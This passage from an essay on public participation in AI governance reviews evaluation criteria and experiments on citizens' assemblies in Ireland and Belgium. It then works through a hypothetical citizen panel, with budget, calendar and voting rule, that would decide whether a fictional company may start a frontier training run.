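The psychologists Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer published a widely used set of criteria for judging public participation in *Public Participation Methods* (2000). Some concern whether the wider public is likely to accept the process. Participants should represent the people affected, nobody should bias the process, it should start early, it should have a real influence on the decision, and outsiders should be able to see how it works. The rest concern how well the organisers run it. Participants need enough time and information, a clear task and a sensible way to reach decisions, and the results should justify the cost. Rowe later helped evaluate GM Nation? partly by such criteria.

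A consultation could do well on everything except influence and still be useless. Influence is also the hardest to measure, as the Danish conferences showed, because a government that follows a panel's advice may have already planned to do the same.

An AI company could largely solve this problem by giving its full plan to an independent trustee before the panel meets. Afterwards, anyone could compare the plan with what the company did. If the plan already included outside testing, the company couldn't claim that it had agreed to it because of the panel. The company could still cheat by putting something absurd in the plan to give up later, so the trustee should also ask staff, in confidence, whether the plan was serious.

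A panel can persuade a company to make a mistake, so an evaluator should check more than the panel's influence. The evaluator should also check whether the members understood the evidence and whether the reasons in their report support its conclusions.

### Does a panel make people accept a decision?

Almost no one affected by a decision will have served on the panel. Studies have tested how people who did not take part react to citizens' assemblies and similar panels, which researchers call mini-publics.

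In *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) focused on people who dislike a decision, since people who get what they want tend to accept it however it was made. They asked 1,309 people in Ireland whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week. Each person then read about an imaginary decision that went against their view. The researchers randomly varied whether a citizens' assembly had taken part, what it recommended, and whether parliament or a referendum made the final decision.

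When the decision followed the assembly's advice, people rated the process 0.96 points fairer on a scale from 0 to 10 than when there was no assembly, and they were 0.58 points more willing to accept the result. When the decision went against the assembly's advice, the gain in fairness fell to 0.45 points, and the effect on acceptance was too small to distinguish from chance. A referendum added more than an assembly, about 1.5 points for fairness and 1.2 for acceptance.

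In a Belgian experiment, a government that ignored a citizen panel got less public support than one that decided without a panel. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, had 3,102 people read fictional newspaper articles about how the Flemish government spent €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly selected citizens had advised the government. When the government followed their advice, readers rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it decided alone. When it ignored the advice, they rated the process 0.64 points less fair and were 0.53 points less willing to accept the decision. Following half of the advice also lowered support slightly, although the researchers treat that result as exploratory.

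The two experiments differ on how much damage a company would do by ignoring a panel. In the Irish study, whenever parliament rejected an assembly's advice, the assembly had taken the reader's side, which may have consoled some people. The Belgian readers had more varied views of the outcome. The countries and subjects also differed.

Both experiments suggest that the reply matters more than the panel. Már and Gastil (2021) found that telling people details of a panel's design did not raise their trust in it, and one result suggested that hearing about balanced testimony lowered their trust.

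These studies dealt with governments, and people may react differently to a company that nobody elected. In Ireland, the benefits came mainly from people who distrusted politicians, so a panel might also help a distrusted company. That would be worrying if the company had done nothing to deserve more trust.

### Participation as cover

Critics argue that companies use participation to give a democratic appearance to decisions they have already made. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that participation is often work and say companies should recognise it as such. They also call for a database of failed projects so that organisers can learn from them.

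*Power to the People?* (Birhane et al., 2022) describes how large American companies involved office workers in designing new office technology in the 1970s and 1980s, hoping to make better products more cheaply. The products improved, but the workers were very unlikely to gain any power by taking part. Birhane and colleagues also object to counting people as participants just because a company has trained a model on their social media posts, writing that "to participate, requires knowing that one is participating."

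Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that a company can exclude people by leaving a subject off the agenda, even if everyone attends. They want the public to be able to challenge AI companies from outside as well. To do this, people need to be able to organise, get information from independent sources, and take complaints to a body the company doesn't control.

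Several signs suggest that a consultation is mainly for show:

- The company has already signed the contracts that the consultation is supposed to be about.
- It can't name an answer that would change its plan.
- It chose the question, the participants and the experts itself.
- It publishes its own summary but not the participants' report.
- It adopts only the recommendations that cost it almost nothing.
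- It has set no date for a reply, and nobody outside will check whether it keeps its promises.

Most of these signs prove little by themselves. A company may have a good reason to reject an expensive recommendation, as OpenAI probably did when it refused to allow more closely targeted political content. The second sign is the most telling and the easiest to check, because a journalist can ask the company before the first meeting what the panel would have to say for the company to cancel or delay the project.

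Ovadya and colleagues reply that organisations need practice and that it's fairer to compare them with their past behaviour than with an ideal. That is reasonable for a first attempt. But if a company has run several consultations and still promises nothing, it probably isn't working towards a commitment.

### A worked example: the panel and the calendar

Suppose a fictional American company called Larkfield wants to train a new frontier model. Every choice and figure in this example is an assumption unless the text gives a source. Assume that the training run will cost $500 million and last 100 days, that Larkfield must sign the contract for computing power in about six months, and that no law requires it to consult anyone.

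Larkfield hires a university to run the panel and pays it in full at the start, so Larkfield can't threaten to withhold the money. The panel's question is "On what conditions, if any, should Larkfield begin this training run?" Members may answer that no conditions would be enough.

The assumed panel has 100 seats:

- 70 seats go to American adults. The university draws them by lottery, with quotas for age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI.
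- 20 seats are for people in other countries. The university uses the Global Assembly's lottery of places, with help from local organisers.
- Ten seats are for people with a direct stake. Five live near the data centre and five do work that Larkfield expects the model to take over. The university draws them by lottery too.

Giving people abroad a fifth of the seats is a compromise, because Larkfield would probably reject a panel with only four Americans. People with a direct stake get ten seats, far more than their share of the population would justify, because a lottery would probably miss them.

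If 3% of the Americans invited agree to take part, which is within the usual range, 20,000 letters will produce 600 volunteers for the 70 American seats.

The university spends 12 weeks (an assumed figure) recruiting panel members and preparing the briefing, and critics of the company check every page of it. During this time, Larkfield gives its full plan to the trustee. The panel then has 12 weeks to do its work.

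| Week | What happens (assumed calendar) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Online, Larkfield presents the plan and two critics respond. Members get access to the company's existing models |
| 2 | First weekend. Members learn the basics, write their own questions and choose witnesses |
| 3 to 4 | Outside evaluators look for answers inside the company |
| 5 | Second weekend. Members question the witnesses in public |
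| 6 to 7 | Members read, talk to people at home and hold two online sessions |
| 8 | Third weekend. Members draft conditions and choose tests and limits |
| 9 | Larkfield and its critics correct factual errors. The university updates the briefing |
| 10 | Fourth weekend. Members vote in secret, and the university publishes the report with any dissents |
| 11 to 12 | Larkfield replies, members judge the reply online, and the trustee decides whether the gate opens |

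This gives members about ten days of work, roughly half the OECD's average for citizens' assemblies. The schedule is tight, but AI models' time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.7 even in these 12 weeks at the rate METR measured, so the calendar includes an update before the vote.

### What the panel costs and what it sees

All the prices below are assumptions.

| Item | How the cost is worked out | Cost |
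| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay for members | 100 people × 10 days × $250 | $250,000 |
| Travel, hotels and childcare for Americans | 80 people × 4 weekends × $900 | $288,000 |
| Local venues and interpreters abroad | 20 people × $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Recruitment | 20,000 letters at $2, plus $60,000 for local organisers | $100,000 |
| Facilitators | 13 people × 10 days × $1,000 | $130,000 |
| University staff | 8 people × 6 months × $12,000 | $576,000 |
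| Briefing and witnesses | Fees and travel, including for critics | $150,000 |
| Evaluators inside the company | 2 people × 6 months × $25,000 | $300,000 |
| Main venue and broadcasting | 4 weekends × $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Independent assessment | A small team and a public survey | $200,000 |
| Reserve | 15% of the total so far | $359,000 |
| **Total** | | **$2,753,000** |

That is about $27,500 per member, much more than Climate Assembly UK cost per member but less than the French climate convention did. The whole panel would cost only 0.55% as much as the training run, or 1.1% even if every price in the panel's budget were twice as high as assumed.

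Larkfield publishes the model's purpose, who expects to profit from it, its rough size compared with the last model, the kinds of data, its risk estimates and who disagrees with those estimates. It keeps secret its training methods, the details of its security and anything that would help someone misuse the model, but it publishes a list of the subjects it withholds, with a reason for each. Two outside evaluators read everything and answer the members' questions, and they must say whenever the company has stopped them from answering. This assumes a lot about what Larkfield would agree to, since evaluators' current agreements are narrower.

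### The gate and the reply

Members mark each recommendation as essential or advisory, and each essential condition needs a simple majority. They then vote on whether the run may begin if Larkfield meets the essential conditions. In this example, at least 67 of the 100 members must vote yes. If fewer do, Larkfield can't start the run for six months, after which it may bring a revised plan to a new panel.

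The high threshold protects against approval by chance. If the public were evenly split, a purely random panel of 100 would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing 67 votes in favour. But if 60% of the public would approve the run after studying it, the panel would still block it about 91% of the time. The rule is meant to put the burden of proof on the company, which is easier to defend for a system that could cause a catastrophe than for an ordinary product.

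The ten members with a direct stake can't decide the vote alone, but they have some influence. If all ten vote no, the run needs the support of 74% of the other members. If all ten vote yes, it needs 63%.

Larkfield has two weeks to reply in writing to each recommendation. It must meet every essential condition before it can pass the gate. It can adopt an advisory recommendation or decline it, giving the reason, the cost of adopting it and the name of the manager responsible. The members then publish their opinion of the reply.

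Suppose one essential condition is that the evaluators test the model when the run is a quarter, half and three-quarters finished, and that the trustee orders the run stopped if the model passes a limit the panel has set. Larkfield could be tempted to ignore the order. If most of the $500 million goes on computing power, each idle day costs nearly $5 million. If Larkfield has left a $100 million deposit with the trustee, which it loses if it breaks the agreement, a pause of more than about three weeks would cost it more than losing the deposit.

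A better safeguard is a clause in the computing contract that lets the supplier provide the chips only while the trustee's permission is in force. A supplier would have to accept the clause, probably for a fee, and the clause can't stop Larkfield from using chips it already owns. A law would be harder to evade and might make the deposit unnecessary.

The process reaches L3 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale if Larkfield promises to do this only once, and L4 if it promises to do it before every run above a certain size.

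### Deciding whether it worked

The university publishes the test of success before the first meeting, so that nobody can choose a flattering one later. Under the assumed test, the panel succeeds if Larkfield obeys the result at the gate, replies to every recommendation on time, and either changes something important in its original plan or shows that the members examined the plan properly and approved it. An outside team checks a year later whether Larkfield has kept its promises.

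The team also surveys 2,000 people who had no part in the process. It tells half of them how Larkfield reached its decision, including what the panel said, and tells the other half only the decision. If half of each group dislikes the decision, and answers vary as much as those in the Irish experiment, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 points on a ten-point scale. It would therefore probably detect an effect as large as the one the Irish researchers found when the decision followed the assembly's advice.

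The survey result shouldn't be used to judge whether the panel succeeded. If people trust Larkfield more but the company has broken its promises, the panel has done harm by making the company look more trustworthy than it is. If the panel says no and Larkfield cancels the contract, the panel has succeeded, even if most people surveyed would have liked the model.
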